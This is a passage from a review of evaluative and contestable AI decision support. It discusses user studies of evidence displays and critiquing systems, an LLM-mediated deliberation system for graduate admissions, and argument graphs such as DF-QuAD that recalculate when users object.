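A third experiment partly does this for the form of the recommendation. In *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition*, Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues (2025) asked 275 people to watch for illegal fishing. In each of six scenarios, a map showed a vessel's path toward one of three ports. Participants estimated where it was heading and then judged whether the Coast Guard should intervene. The AI was right half the time.

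One group saw the AI's predicted answer with an explanation, and a second group also saw the probability of each possible answer. For each possible answer, the third group saw the vessel movement that most supported it and the one that counted most against it, but not the prediction or the probabilities. The researchers recalculated the weight of evidence as the vessel moved, taking the point where it was highest as the strongest support and the point where it dropped most as the strongest objection. For example, if a car drives past the turning for a petrol station, that is the evidence against the petrol station being its destination.

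The table shows the number of scenarios, out of six, in which the evidence group had a significantly better or worse Brier score.

| Decision | Compared with | Evidence better | Evidence worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Plain recommendation | 3 | 3 |
| Destination | Recommendation with probabilities | 1 | 0 |
| Coast Guard | Plain recommendation | 1 | 2 |
| Coast Guard | Recommendation with probabilities | 2 | 0 |

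Evidence and probabilities led to much the same decisions about the destination. Compared with the plain recommendation, both adding probabilities to it and replacing it with evidence made people score significantly worse in the first two scenarios and significantly better in the sixth. This suggests that much of the effect of evidence comes from showing how unsure the model is, which a probability can do more simply. Evidence had a small advantage over probabilities on the Coast Guard decision. That decision had only two possible answers, so this result does not fit the idea that evidence is useful mainly when there are several hypotheses.

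Alshehri and colleagues conclude that showing evidence improves decisions in complex scenarios. They classed the first two scenarios as simple and the other four as complex. Evidence led to better decisions about the destination than the plain recommendation did in three of the four complex scenarios. But a plain recommendation helps when it is right and misleads when it is wrong, so one would expect a similar pattern if the AI happened to be right in the first three scenarios and wrong in the last three. In that case, complexity might have little to do with the result.

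On the destination decision, the evidence group over-relied on the model significantly less than both other groups but under-relied on it significantly more. The house-price experiment showed the same tradeoff, also with a model that was wrong half the time. On the Coast Guard decision, neither kind of error clearly changed.

### Following the evidence to a wrong answer

Withholding the recommendation does not stop people from being misled. In a second experiment by Le and colleagues, 95 new participants answered the same 12 questions and explained each choice in writing. The researchers kept this experiment separate because having to give reasons makes people think harder, which could have distorted the first results. On ten of the 12 questions, participants who had evidence on all three prices were the most likely of the three groups to cite it. The other two groups relied more on the features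 of the house and their own background knowledge.

This attention to the evidence helped people notice when two answers had similar support. For one house, the evidence for a low price was about as strong as the evidence for a medium one, and a participant wrote that "Both medium or low could be viable". The recommendation group would have seen only one answer for this house and had less reason to suspect that another was about as well supported.

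For another house, all six features supported a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. All 31 participants in the evidence group chose medium, although they could see the house's features and were free to disagree. The right answer was high. Le and colleagues call this "deceptive evidence".

Deceptive evidence is hard to avoid in this design because the weights come from the same model as the prediction. When the model is uncertain, the weights are usually mixed, and a careful reader can see the uncertainty. But when it is confident and wrong, the weights all favor the wrong answer, and the user sees what looks like an overwhelming case for it. This kind of evidence therefore probably protects people best against mistakes that a stated probability would also have revealed.

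Other kinds of evidence, such as text from outside the model, may be better at exposing confident mistakes. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave 208 people an AI fact-checker that labelled claims true or false, and participants could click to read the two documents behind each verdict. Each person judged eight claims, deciding each time whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. A reader who finds that a document contradicts the verdict learns something about the claim itself, not only about the model.

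Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source of information, regardless of whether the AI was right or confident. In a pilot with five people, some had become so absorbed in the documents that they ignored the AI, so the researchers reworded the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim. Participants who also received a written explanation used the documents less often, though they returned to them when the explanation seemed flawed. Because everyone in the study had access to the documents, it cannot show whether having them improves decisions.

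Easy access may explain part of this enthusiasm. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people opened the links to an LLM's sources only 22% to 28% of the time.

People who do look at evidence may not use it in the way Miller hopes. Alshehri and colleagues found that participants given probabilities took about 15% longer than those given evidence. They suspect that people with evidence looked for support for what they already thought, without examining every option. When Kornowicz asked participants in the income experiment how they had made their estimates, those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 characteristics, compared with 1.6 among those with evidence on request. He thinks people may have left some of the thinking to the system. That is plausible, but about half of those with evidence on request wrote about the AI in their answers, and they may have mentioned fewer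 characteristics for that reason.

### What people prefer

Studies of evaluative AI often ask people whether they like it, not whether it helps them. Le and colleagues found that people shown evidence and people shown a recommendation gave similar ratings for control, difficulty, complexity, trust and willingness to use the system often, although Miller's argument suggests that people shown evidence would feel more in control and find it harder work. Only the group with unlabelled evidence was clearly less happy. In the maritime study, participants found the explanations that came with a plain recommendation somewhat more satisfying and more detailed than the evidence, and found the evidence system less predictable.

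In both studies each person used only one system, so participants couldn't compare systems. Le's group has also designed a study of its skin-cancer tool that lets them do so. Each participant assesses eight images with a recommendation and eight with evidence for and against the seven diagnoses, then says which system was better and explains why in an interview. This is a good way to find out what users want, but measuring accuracy would need many participants because each sees only eight images per system.

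Studies with no comparison can also produce favourable ratings. *An approach to Evaluative AI through Large Language Models*, by Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, describes a system called EADS. It applies three standard explanation methods to the same model, and each method labels every feature as a pro, a con or neutral for each possible answer. EADS then calculates how far the methods agree, and an LLM presents the results in conversation. If two methods call a feature a con and the third calls it neutral, the user sees a consensus of 77%. This figure could easily give users false confidence, because all three methods describe the same model and can agree completely about a feature that the model weighs wrongly.

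To test EADS, the researchers gave 50 people an online discussion post and ten ready-made exchanges with the system, then asked whether the post came from a forum on atheism, Christianity, space or computer graphics. 88% correctly chose atheism. An ordinary classifier, working on its own, correctly labelled 91.2% of 319 atheism posts. The two figures come from different sets of posts, so they don't show whether people with EADS did better or worse than the classifier. The study also had no group that read the post alone, so we can't tell how many people would have recognised it without EADS.

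About two-thirds of the participants were satisfied with EADS, and a similar share thought it could help people make informed decisions. They gave these ratings after learning the right answer, and most had answered correctly.

Specialists were less easily satisfied in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025). The study showed ten real cases to eight physicians from two German epilepsy departments. All the patients had briefly lost consciousness, and the possible causes were an epileptic seizure, fainting, or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles epilepsy but has psychological causes. The physicians made their own diagnosis and then rated three short arguments from an AI system. One named two findings that supported the diagnosis, another described how the findings would have to change to make a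 different diagnosis more likely, and the third used the findings to rule out the other two diagnoses.

The study could not show whether the arguments improved anyone's diagnosis, because the physicians committed to a diagnosis before seeing them. There was also almost no room for improvement, since all the physicians made the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases, and the only exceptions in the other two were two physicians who gave no answer.

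The physicians found the supporting argument the easiest to understand and the most plausible, and rated the argument that ruled out alternatives lower. Yet ruling out alternatives was among the things they did most often when explaining their own diagnoses. They also said that in most cases they would not use any of the AI's arguments to explain a diagnosis to a colleague. In interviews, they complained that the system gave the same kinds of argument for every case, however simple or ambiguous, and never showed how certain the prediction was or how far they could rely on the explanation. Liedeker and colleagues think the arguments need to be more specific to each case, as the physicians' own explanations often were. One physician made a diagnosis by connecting the typical course of a seizure with electrical activity in the left temporal lobe, which the system would have listed as two findings.

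## Comparing the user's reasoning with the machine's

The epilepsy system generated its arguments without any information about how the physicians had reached their own diagnoses. In a comparison design, the user states a hypothesis and the reasons for it, and the system responds to those reasons.

In Miller's skin-lesion prototype, which only displays evidence, every dermatologist who selects basal cell carcinoma sees the same pros and cons. A system that compared its reasoning with the user's would respond differently to two dermatologists who favoured that diagnosis for different reasons. Ordinary chat also responds to the user's reasons, but a general-purpose chatbot may have no settled assessment of the case to compare them with, and may just agree. To locate the disagreement, a system needs a model that already specifies how each finding bears on each hypothesis.

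Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, argues that tools like these, which contribute to a person's reasoning before she reaches a conclusion, are better than systems that "recommend and defend". Koon also suggests a looser version, in which an LLM looks for fallacies and biases in reasoning without taking a view on what is true. This avoids disputes about the facts, but it would not help a radiologist who reasons well from a misread scan.

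### Miller's procedure

Miller sketches a comparison procedure in one sentence of his research agenda. When the user names evidence that supports a hypothesis, the system highlights other evidence strongly against it, along with any other hypotheses that the same evidence strongly supports. If the user names evidence against a hypothesis, the system does the reverse.

In the three-diagnosis example, finding 1 had weights of +0.22 for A, +0.85 for B and −1.79 for C, and finding 2 had weights of −1.61, +0.88 and +0.13. Suppose "strongly" means a weight of at least 0.8 in either direction. The table shows what the system would highlight for four doctors.

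| The doctor's view | Other evidence strongly against it | Other hypotheses her evidence strongly supports |
|---|---|---|
| A, because of finding 1 | Finding 2 (−1.61) | B (+0.85) |
| B, because of finding 1 | None | None |
| C, because of finding 2 | Finding 1 (−1.79) | B (+0.88) |
| C, because of finding 1 | None | B (+0.85) |

Finding 1 does support A a little, so the doctor who favours A has said nothing false, but she has overlooked finding 2 and missed that finding 1 favours B more. The procedure draws her attention to both points, and she has to read two numbers instead of six. It also gives her evidence against her initial idea, which is what helped Rudolph's anaesthesiology residents most.

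The doctor who favours B gets no objection, so users can again work out the model's preference, this time by trying each diagnosis and seeing which one draws none. If the model is confident and wrong, the doctor with the right diagnosis will face the strongest objections.

The last row shows a gap in the procedure. This doctor thinks finding 1 supports C, when it is strong evidence against C. But the system looks only for *other* evidence against her hypothesis, and finding 2 slightly favours it. The system tells her that finding 1 also supports B, but not that it counts against C. Miller's wording assumes the user is right about which way her evidence points. A working system would need to check that first, which is easy when it has the weights.

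Miller also mentions a simpler option. The user chooses an answer, and the system intervenes only if it disagrees by more than some threshold, in which case it shows the answers it rates most likely. A radiologist who usually agrees with the model would rarely be interrupted. However, this version doesn't take her reasons into account, and it still recommends answers when it intervenes.

### Critiquing systems

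The idea of responding to the user's own solution is about forty years old. Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, defines a critiquing system, or critic, as a program that takes a description of the problem and the user's partial or finished solution, and critiques that solution. An expert system, by contrast, takes only the problem and produces its own solution. Irandoust traces the term "critic" to a 1986 work by Perry Miller (not Tim Miller), whose ATTENDING system critiqued an anaesthetist's plan for a patient.

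Irandoust thinks critics can help with two weaknesses of expert systems. An expert system needs a fully specified problem, and it leaves users to accept or reject a solution they had no part in creating and may not understand. A critic can be useful with much less knowledge, just as a spellchecker can flag mistakes without knowing what the writer wants to say. But a critic with limited knowledge will miss some mistakes, and users may take a lack of criticism as approval.

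A critic can find fault in two ways. A differential critic works out its own solution and reports where the user's differs, while an analytical critic checks the user's solution against rules or principles and may have no solution of its own. The difference matters for over-reliance because a differential critic with the wrong answer will mark the right one as wrong, whereas an analytical critic gives the user no answer to copy. An analytical critic's rules can still be wrong or fail to fit the case.

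In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested a critic with medical laboratory technologists who had to identify the antibodies in a patient's blood. A missed antibody could attack transfused blood. Across four cases, technologists with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often than those without decision support (p < 0.000005).

This is good evidence that a critic can help trained staff with a real task. But the study compared the critic only with no support, so it does not show that critiquing works better than recommending. The pooled result also does not show whether the critic still helped where its knowledge was inadequate, which is when a user most needs to be able to ignore it.

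Critics also need information about the user's reasoning. Fischer, Nakakoji and colleagues, in *Embedding critics in design environments*, argue that critics are most effective inside the software where people do their work. An embedded critic can examine a half-finished design directly, so the designer doesn't have to stop and describe it. But a finished diagnosis or design does not always reveal the reasons behind it, so a system that responds to those reasons usually has to ask the user for them.

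### Human-AI Deliberation

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, built a system that does ask. Their example is graduate admissions, where the user estimates an applicant's chance of getting an offer. The process has four steps:

1. The user moves a slider for each attribute of the applicant, such as grades or recommendation letters, to show how many percentage points it adds to or takes from the chance of admission. Only after she submits these scores does she see the AI's.
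2. The system sets the two sets of scores side by side and points out large differences. If the user gives the applicant's grades −5 points and the AI gives them +13, they differ by 18 points, which is above the threshold of 15 that the researchers used to define a conflict.
3. The user and the system discuss the differences in a chat window. She can defend her score, question the AI's, or raise any other attribute.
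4. Either side can change its scores, which immediately changes its overall prediction.

A simple statistical model, trained on invented but realistic applicants, makes the predictions, and an LLM, GPT-3.5, handles the conversation. When the user says that a grade average is "only slightly below average", the software classifies this as a claim about how the applicant compares with others, looks up the relevant figures in the training data, and prompts the LLM to write a reply consistent with the statistical model. This reduces the risk that the LLM will invent evidence. Ma and colleagues call the scores weights of evidence, but the AI's are SHAP scores.

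The AI changes a score according to this formula:

new AI score = [(1 − *U*) × AI score + *S* × user's score] ÷ (1 − *U* + *S*)

*U* is the AI's uncertainty and *S* is the strength of the user's argument, both on a scale from 0 to 1. To find *S*, the LLM rates the argument on nine criteria, including clarity, logic, relevance and evidence, and the software averages the ratings. Suppose *U* is 0.2 and the user's argument about grades is fairly weak, with an *S* of 0.4. The AI's score falls from +13 to (0.8 × 13 − 0.4 × 5) ÷ 1.2 = +7. If the AI had given the applicant a 54% chance of admission, its prediction would drop to 48%, perhaps turning an acceptance into a rejection. With a stronger argument, rated 0.8, the score would fall to +4.

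The formula has some odd consequences. Unless an argument gets a grade of exactly zero, it moves the AI towards the user, so even a terrible argument helps her slightly. She can also move the AI further by repeating herself. If she makes the weak argument three times and gets the same grade each time, the AI's score falls from +13 to +7, then +3, then almost zero. And when the AI is completely uncertain, with a *U* of 1, it adopts the user's score however weak her argument is.

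### What the admissions experiment found

Ma and colleagues tested the system on 153 people in the US who had been admitted to a graduate programme. One group used the deliberation system, a second saw the AI's prediction and its scores without discussion, and a third worked without AI. Both groups with AI had to make their own prediction first. Each participant judged four applicants, whom the researchers had chosen because they were hard for both people and the model to judge. The model was right about 80% of the applicants in its test data but only about half of those chosen for the study.

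| | Deliberation | Recommendation with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 48 | 51 |
| Right decisions | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Over-reliance | 47% | 65% |
| Under-reliance | 32% | 29% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 23% | 51% |
| Median time per decision (seconds) | 236 | 33 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 5.5 |

All these differences were significant except the one in under-reliance. The accuracy of the 54 participants without AI was between that of the two groups and did not differ significantly from either.

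An AI that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question is no better than a coin toss, so people lose nothing by ignoring it. In that last comparison, the deliberation group came close to ignoring it. Its typical member moved less than a tenth of the way from her first estimate towards the AI's, compared with just over half in the group without discussion. The system may therefore have done little more than protect people from bad advice. That protection is useful, but it does not show that people and the AI reached better answers together.

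Ma and colleagues conclude that deliberation reduced over-reliance without increasing under-reliance, but their study was too small to rule out an increase. Based on the reported averages and spreads, the true change in under-reliance could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 14. If it is a rise of 3 points, as observed, deliberation passes the break-even test whenever the AI is right less than about 86% of the time. If it is a rise of 14 points, that threshold drops to about 56%. The researchers also warn that the benefits may not carry over to a more accurate AI.

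Deliberation also took about 200 seconds longer per decision, or roughly 45 minutes of extra work for each additional right answer. If the reliance rates stayed the same with an AI that is right 80% of the time, deliberation would prevent only about one error per 100 decisions, and preventing each error would take more than four hours. That might be acceptable for a few difficult admissions cases, but not for a radiologist's daily list. In a pilot with eight or ten cases per person, participants lost interest after three or four and dragged the sliders without discussing anything.

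It is also unclear which part of the system helped. The deliberation group had to judge every attribute separately, could see how the applicant compared with others, and spent seven times as long on each case. Any of these might improve a decision without an exchange of arguments. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to remove the components one at a time to find out.

Of the 48 participants, 43 thought the discussion had helped them make better-informed decisions, with 21 saying it had exposed problems with the AI and 15 saying it had made them notice their own mistakes. The model added 11 points for applicants from the US and subtracted 4 for applicants from Asia, and 15 participants noticed bias of this kind. The group without discussion saw the same kind of scores but had nowhere to comment on them, so we can't tell whether the discussion made the bias easier to notice.

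People had mixed feelings when the AI changed its position. Some felt that it had listened to them, 11 thought it conceded too much, and 13 were unsure why or how it had changed. One wondered whether it had responded to his argument or was simply "programmed to do so". Irandoust cites a suggestion that criticism from a computer is easier to tolerate than criticism from a person because it stays private. Even so, the deliberation group was significantly less satisfied than the group that worked alone.

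The experiment showed that objections changed the AI's predictions. It measured the quality of people's final decisions, but not whether the AI's revised predictions were more accurate than its original ones.

### Changing evidence, hypotheses and scores

An argument in the admissions system changes the AI's scores, but a user may also disagree with the AI about the facts of the case or the list of possible answers. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* presents a system that lets the user change all three. The title refers to Klein and colleagues' theory of how experts decide, in which the "data" are what someone observes and the "frame" is the hypothesis she uses to make sense of them. People look for a frame that fits the data, then use the frame to decide what further data to look for.

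The proposal turns this into a loop with three operations. The system extracts evidence from the raw information, retrieves hypotheses that might explain the evidence, and scores each from 0 to 1 on how well it does so. If the best score reaches a set threshold, the process stops. Otherwise, the system or the user looks for more evidence, more hypotheses or both.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the score is the probability of each diagnosis in the three-diagnosis example. With finding 1 alone, B leads with 0.54, so the search continues. Finding 2 raises B to 0.82, and the search could stop there. But if the doctor checks finding 2 and sees that it is absent, this correction puts A in the lead with 0.57, which is below the threshold, so the search resumes.

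In the proposal's prototype for diagnosing skin cancer, a model estimates seven visual features of a lesion, such as streaks or a network of pigment, then predicts the diagnosis from them. A heatmap shows roughly which part of the image led to each estimate. The dermatologist can correct a feature, or mark a suspicious area and have the system suggest what it might contain. The list of likely diagnoses then updates. In the paper's example, melanoma appears on the list only after the dermatologist's correction. The display uses different colours for evidence the dermatologist has confirmed and evidence she hasn't checked.

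She can also change the scoring by removing a piece of evidence from the case for a diagnosis or moving it to the case against. The researchers expect this to be rare in skin cancer, where specialists largely agree on what each feature means.

These interventions don't deserve equal trust. A dermatologist who says that a lesion has no streaks is making a claim that a colleague could check against the image. Adding a hypothesis does little harm, since the system still scores it against the evidence. But if she decides that streaks should count against melanoma, she is overruling a pattern that the model learned from many patients, based on one case. A system that allows all three interventions should probably make the last one the hardest.

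The researchers planned a study with dermatologists but reported no results, so the case for the design rests on theory. The prototype chooses its list of diagnoses by conformal prediction, which makes the list long enough to include the right answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. The method sets the length using cases that resemble the new one. Once users start editing the evidence, that resemblance may no longer hold, and the list could miss the right diagnosis more often than intended, a possibility that also needs testing.

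### When the user knows something the model cannot see

Suppose the doctor who favours A has noticed something on examination that the system has no field for. Miller's procedure can only show her again that finding 2 counts against A. Miller says that the record of a decision should include evidence that the user had but the system did not, though recording it does not help the doctor decide how much it matters.

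This situation seems to be common. In a pilot of the admissions system, Ma and colleagues sorted 226 statements that people made while arguing with the AI. The largest group, 34%, drew on personal experience, beliefs or rules of thumb rather than the data. One participant gave more weight to the applicant's personal statement because it was the only part of the application in the applicant's own words. The system leaves such arguments to the LLM, which has no relevant data to consult and must stay consistent with the statistical model's prediction. In the main experiment, 15 of the 48 participants complained that the AI relied too much on data over logic, and ten complained that it failed to consider human reasoning.

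A comparison system could do better by calculating how strong the missing evidence would have to be. Findings 1 and 2 together are 8.4 times as likely under B as under A (0.42 ÷ 0.05). If the three diagnoses were equally likely at first, A becomes more probable than B only if the doctor's observation is more than 8.4 times as likely under A as under B. This assumes that the observation is independent of the other findings once the diagnosis is known. If she thinks it is 20 times as likely under A as under either alternative, the probability of A rises from 10% to 68%, and she is right to overrule the system. If she thinks it is only three times as likely, she should still prefer B.

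None of the systems described here does this, and doctors may find such ratios hard to estimate. But the calculation gives the user a specific question to answer about her own evidence, and it doesn't require the model to interpret what she saw.

### When the user is confidently wrong

Now suppose that the doctor's observation is mistaken, or that she misremembers the textbook. The system cannot distinguish this case from the previous one, because in both she gives a reason that the model cannot check. A system that gives way to such reasons will adopt her errors along with her knowledge, and one that refuses to give way will reject both.

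The update formula in Ma's system depends on an LLM's rating of each argument. Some of the nine rating criteria, such as evidence and credibility, ought to favour true claims, but a fluent and well-organised falsehood could still score highly. Ma and colleagues raise this danger and ask who would be accountable if the AI started with the right prediction and the discussion led it to a wrong one.

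How often this happens depends on who tends to be right when the two disagree. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the AI is right 80% of the time and the user 55%, and that their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 47% of all cases, made up of 36% where the AI is right and 11% where the user is. The AI is therefore right in about three-quarters of their disagreements, and a rule that always moves it towards the user will usually move it away from the truth. To make up for this, the grade for argument strength would have to separate good objections from bad ones very well. The same rule would do much less damage on the hard cases in the experiment, where people and the AI were about equally accurate. The LLM itself may also defer to mistaken users, which is also a problem when people edit a model's evidence.

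Users may also object to a model's reasoning because they think it is unfair. When participants challenged the points that the model deducted from Asian applicants, some said that nationality should not count, whether or not it predicted who got in. Removing the deduction could make the model worse at predicting biased admissions decisions and still be the right thing to do. A system that grades every objection by its likely effect on accuracy could therefore give a valid objection a low grade.

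Keeping the AI's original assessment visible can limit the damage from a bad argument. Ma's interface marks the AI's first and revised predictions with separate lines on a slider, so a user can see how far her arguments have moved the prediction. If the two predictions favor different decisions, she knows that the revised one matches her view only because of her arguments and so doesn't independently support it.

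## Argument graphs that recalculate when a user objects

In the admissions system, the effect of an objection depended on the grade an LLM gave it. Computational argumentation is a branch of AI that represents information as arguments for and against one another. Researchers in this field instead put the machine's reasons into a graph that the user can edit, and a fixed rule recalculates the answer. The same edit to the same graph always has the same effect, but it may not make the answer more accurate.

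### Who contests what

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) reviews who contests AI systems, what they contest and how. The objector may be someone affected by the decision, that person's representative, a professional who uses the system, or a regulator. They may object to a single output, the reasoning behind it, or the whole model.

Their example is a bank whose model refuses loans to people without continuous employment and counts any career break as an interruption. An applicant can object to the refusal without knowing the reason for it. If she learns that the model counted her parental leave as a break, she can object to that step. A regulator who reads the model's rules can object to the definition of continuous employment, which affects every applicant. Objecting to the reasoning or the whole model therefore requires an explanation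 of how the model reached its answer. It also requires what Leofante and colleagues call redress, meaning the system can change when an objection succeeds. For example, the bank might add an exception for parental leave.

The applicant may have a legal right to contest the decision, which the loan officer does not need. Article 22(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as Leofante and colleagues quoted it in 2024, requires safeguards that include "at least the right [...] to contest the decision". The article concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not help a patient whose doctor merely consulted an AI.

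A professional can object before the decision is final. She also usually knows more about the subject than the applicant or patient does, so it is more realistic to let her edit the model's reasoning.

### How a graph turns arguments into an answer

An argument graph is a network of arguments joined by support and attack links. In the type used here, a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, each argument has a base score from 0 to 1, its strength before its supporters and attackers are taken into account. A rule then calculates the final strength of every argument, starting with those that have no supporters or attackers and ending with the claim.

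A common rule is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. It first combines the strengths of an argument's supporters, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, into one number:

*S* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…

It combines the attackers into a number *A* in the same way. An argument with no supporters has *S* = 0, and one with no attackers has *A* = 0. If *b* is the argument's base score, then

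- final strength = *b* + (1 − *b*)(*S* − *A*) if support is at least as strong as attack
- final strength = *b* − *b*(*A* − *S*) if attack is stronger

Suppose the claim is that the patient with the liver scan has echinococcosis, and the claim's base score is 0.5. The small cysts support it with a strength of 0.8, and her high fever attacks it with a strength of 0.4. The final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.70. The table shows the result of each of four changes the radiologist could make.

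| Change | *S* | *A* | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| She suspects a scanner artefact and cuts the cysts to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| She adds a negative blood test as an attacker of 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| She adds the blood test twice, in different words | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.475 |
| She attacks the fever argument, at 0.5, because the patient also has flu | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |

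The last change works through two links. The flu halves the strength of the fever argument, from 0.4 to 0.2, and weakening that argument makes the diagnosis stronger.

If the system accepts any claim that scores above 0.5, entering the blood test once doesn't change its answer, but entering it twice does. The rule counts the two entries as separate reasons, so someone has to notice the duplicate. Repetition also helped users in the admissions system, and a fixed rule doesn't prevent this.

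### Argumentative LLMs

Someone also has to write the arguments and choose the base scores, which used to require a lot of work by experts. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, gave both jobs to an LLM. Their system checks whether a claim is true in three steps:

1. The LLM writes one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it, unless it finds no convincing argument for that side. In a deeper version, it also writes a supporter and an attacker for each of these, for seven arguments including the claim.
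2. For each argument, the LLM states how confident it is, from 0% to 100%, that the argument is valid. This becomes the base score. The claim itself either starts at a neutral 0.5 or gets its own estimate from the LLM.
3. DF-QuAD calculates the claim's final strength, and the system labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

The researchers tested this on 500 claims from each of three datasets, half of them true. One dataset covers common misconceptions, another requires several steps of reasoning, and the third comes from medical exams. They compared the graphs with asking an LLM directly whether the claim was true, asking it for a confidence level, and asking it to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). The table averages accuracy over seven LLMs, all now old, using the paper's results for the shallower graphs.

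| Method | Misconceptions | Several steps | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 72% | 66% | 60% |
| Confidence level | 72% | 65% | 59% |
| Chain of thought | 74% | 68% | 62% |
| Graph, claim starts at 0.5 | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| Graph, LLM scores the claim | 74% | 66% | 58% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that argument graphs perform about as well as chain of thought. This is roughly true when the LLM sets the claim's starting score, but asking the LLM for its confidence without any arguments is about as accurate. Accuracy is clearly lower when the claim starts at 0.5 and the arguments alone determine the final score. The arguments therefore seem to have contributed little to the better results.

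That matters when a user contests a claim, because the graph contains no reasons for the claim's own base score. In one of the paper's examples, the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works has a supporting argument of strength 0.85, an attacking argument of strength 0.70 and a final strength of 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, the claim's base score must have been about 0.71, so the two arguments raised it by only 0.04. A user who disagrees with the 0.71 can overwrite it but can't see where it came from.

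The same limit applies to the claim that these explanations are "faithful". The answer follows from the graph, whereas an LLM's written reasoning may not be what led to its answer. But the base scores come from the LLM, and why it produces a score of 0.85 rather than 0.6 remains hidden.

Better graphs may help more. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026), which uses argument graphs to judge debates, reports a more favourable result. A version of DF-QuAD was 78.4% accurate, compared with 75.1% for an LLM that saw the same graph and judged the debate itself. But in cases where the original model was at least 80% confident, recalculating with the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33.

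### What the guarantee covers

The main attraction of these graphs is a mathematical guarantee about which way an objection can move the claim's strength. Freedman and colleagues call an argument "pro" if its path to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. The patient's flu is a pro argument because it attacks an attacker. Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, adding a pro argument or raising its base score never weakens the claim, and doing the same with a con argument never strengthens it.

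An ordinary chatbot may ignore a user's objection or give in to it completely. With an argument graph, the user at least knows in which direction her objection will change the result.

The guarantee allows the answer to stay the same. If one attacker already has a strength of 1, *A* is 1 and further attackers make no difference. The paper's introduction says that an intervention will have "a measurable effect on the output", which is stronger than what the researchers prove for DF-QuAD. They point out that another rule, quadratic energy, satisfies a stricter version of the guarantee.

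The guarantee also holds whether or not the objection is correct. In the paper's example, an LLM wrongly labels a claim false because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. A user spots a fallacy in that argument and cuts its score to 0.5, which changes the label to true. If the argument had been sound and the label correct, the same edit could have made the label wrong.

The graph must also record the objection as the user meant it. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web application with a slider for each argument's base score and buttons for adding supporters and attackers. Users can also type new information into a chat, and the software classifies which argument it supports or attacks. If the software mislabels an attack as support, the rule will move the claim's score in the wrong direction.

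This kind of mistake does occur. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) reports a test in which an LLM reviewed 112 correct argument graphs and objected to the structure of 11 of them. One type of error was mistaking a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it. On 6.2% of the graphs, the LLM gave different verdicts across three identical requests. It did find nearly all the defects that the researchers had planted.

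Checking every argument by hand is not always practical. *ArgLLM-App* limits graphs to two layers below the claim to avoid overloading people, but it allows up to four supporters and four attackers for each argument, so the largest graph contains 73 arguments (1 + 8 + 64).

### Working backwards from a wanted answer

A user may know which answer she wants without knowing what to change to get it. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, developed an algorithm for this problem that changes only the weights of the links. Each weight is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the strength passing along the link, so it represents how relevant one argument is to another. Earlier work by some of the same researchers changed the arguments' base scores instead.

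The algorithm changes each link weight slightly and measures the effect on the claim's strength. It then adjusts all the weights in proportion to their effects to move the strength toward the target, and repeats both steps until the strength is within 0.01 of the target.

In the liver example, suppose both links start with a weight of 1 and the radiologist wants to reduce the diagnosis from 0.70 to 0.50. Changing the weight of the support link by 0.1 changes the diagnosis by 0.04, while the same change to the attack link changes it by 0.02. The attack link is already at its maximum, so the algorithm can only weaken the support link. It reaches the target at a weight of 0.5, where the cysts contribute 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and cancel the fever.

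Changing the link weights can't produce every score a user might want. If the support link has a weight of 0 and the attack link a weight of 1, the diagnosis falls to 0.30, and the opposite settings raise it to 0.90. No choice of link weights can take it outside that range. The range can also be narrow. In the researchers' own example, a film has a rating of 0.827 and a user wants 0.3, but removing the influence of the acting lowers the rating only to 0.802, and the film's themes and writing matter even less. A calculation from the paper's figures puts the lowest rating that any set of link weights can produce at about 0.78.

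The algorithm reached its target every time on randomly generated graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, and took less than 1.5 seconds on average. The researchers always chose a target in the middle of the possible range, which guaranteed that a solution existed. The experiment did not test whether the requested targets were sensible.

Used carelessly, this tool would help a doctor justify a diagnosis she had already settled on. It may be more useful as a check on her view. To lower the diagnosis's score to 0.50, the radiologist has to believe that the cysts are only half as relevant as they are in the graph. If she has no reason to believe that, she learns that her objection is weak.

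### Rebuilding evaluative AI on argument graphs

Weights of evidence link each finding directly to each hypothesis. In 2026, Yin, Miller and colleagues proposed replacing these weights with argument graphs, in which findings can also support or attack one another, and so can hypotheses. Their example has three layers. Symptoms such as a cough count for or against diagnoses such as viral pneumonia, which in turn count for or against treatments. A diagnosis is therefore both a hypothesis that the symptoms bear on and evidence about which treatment to use.

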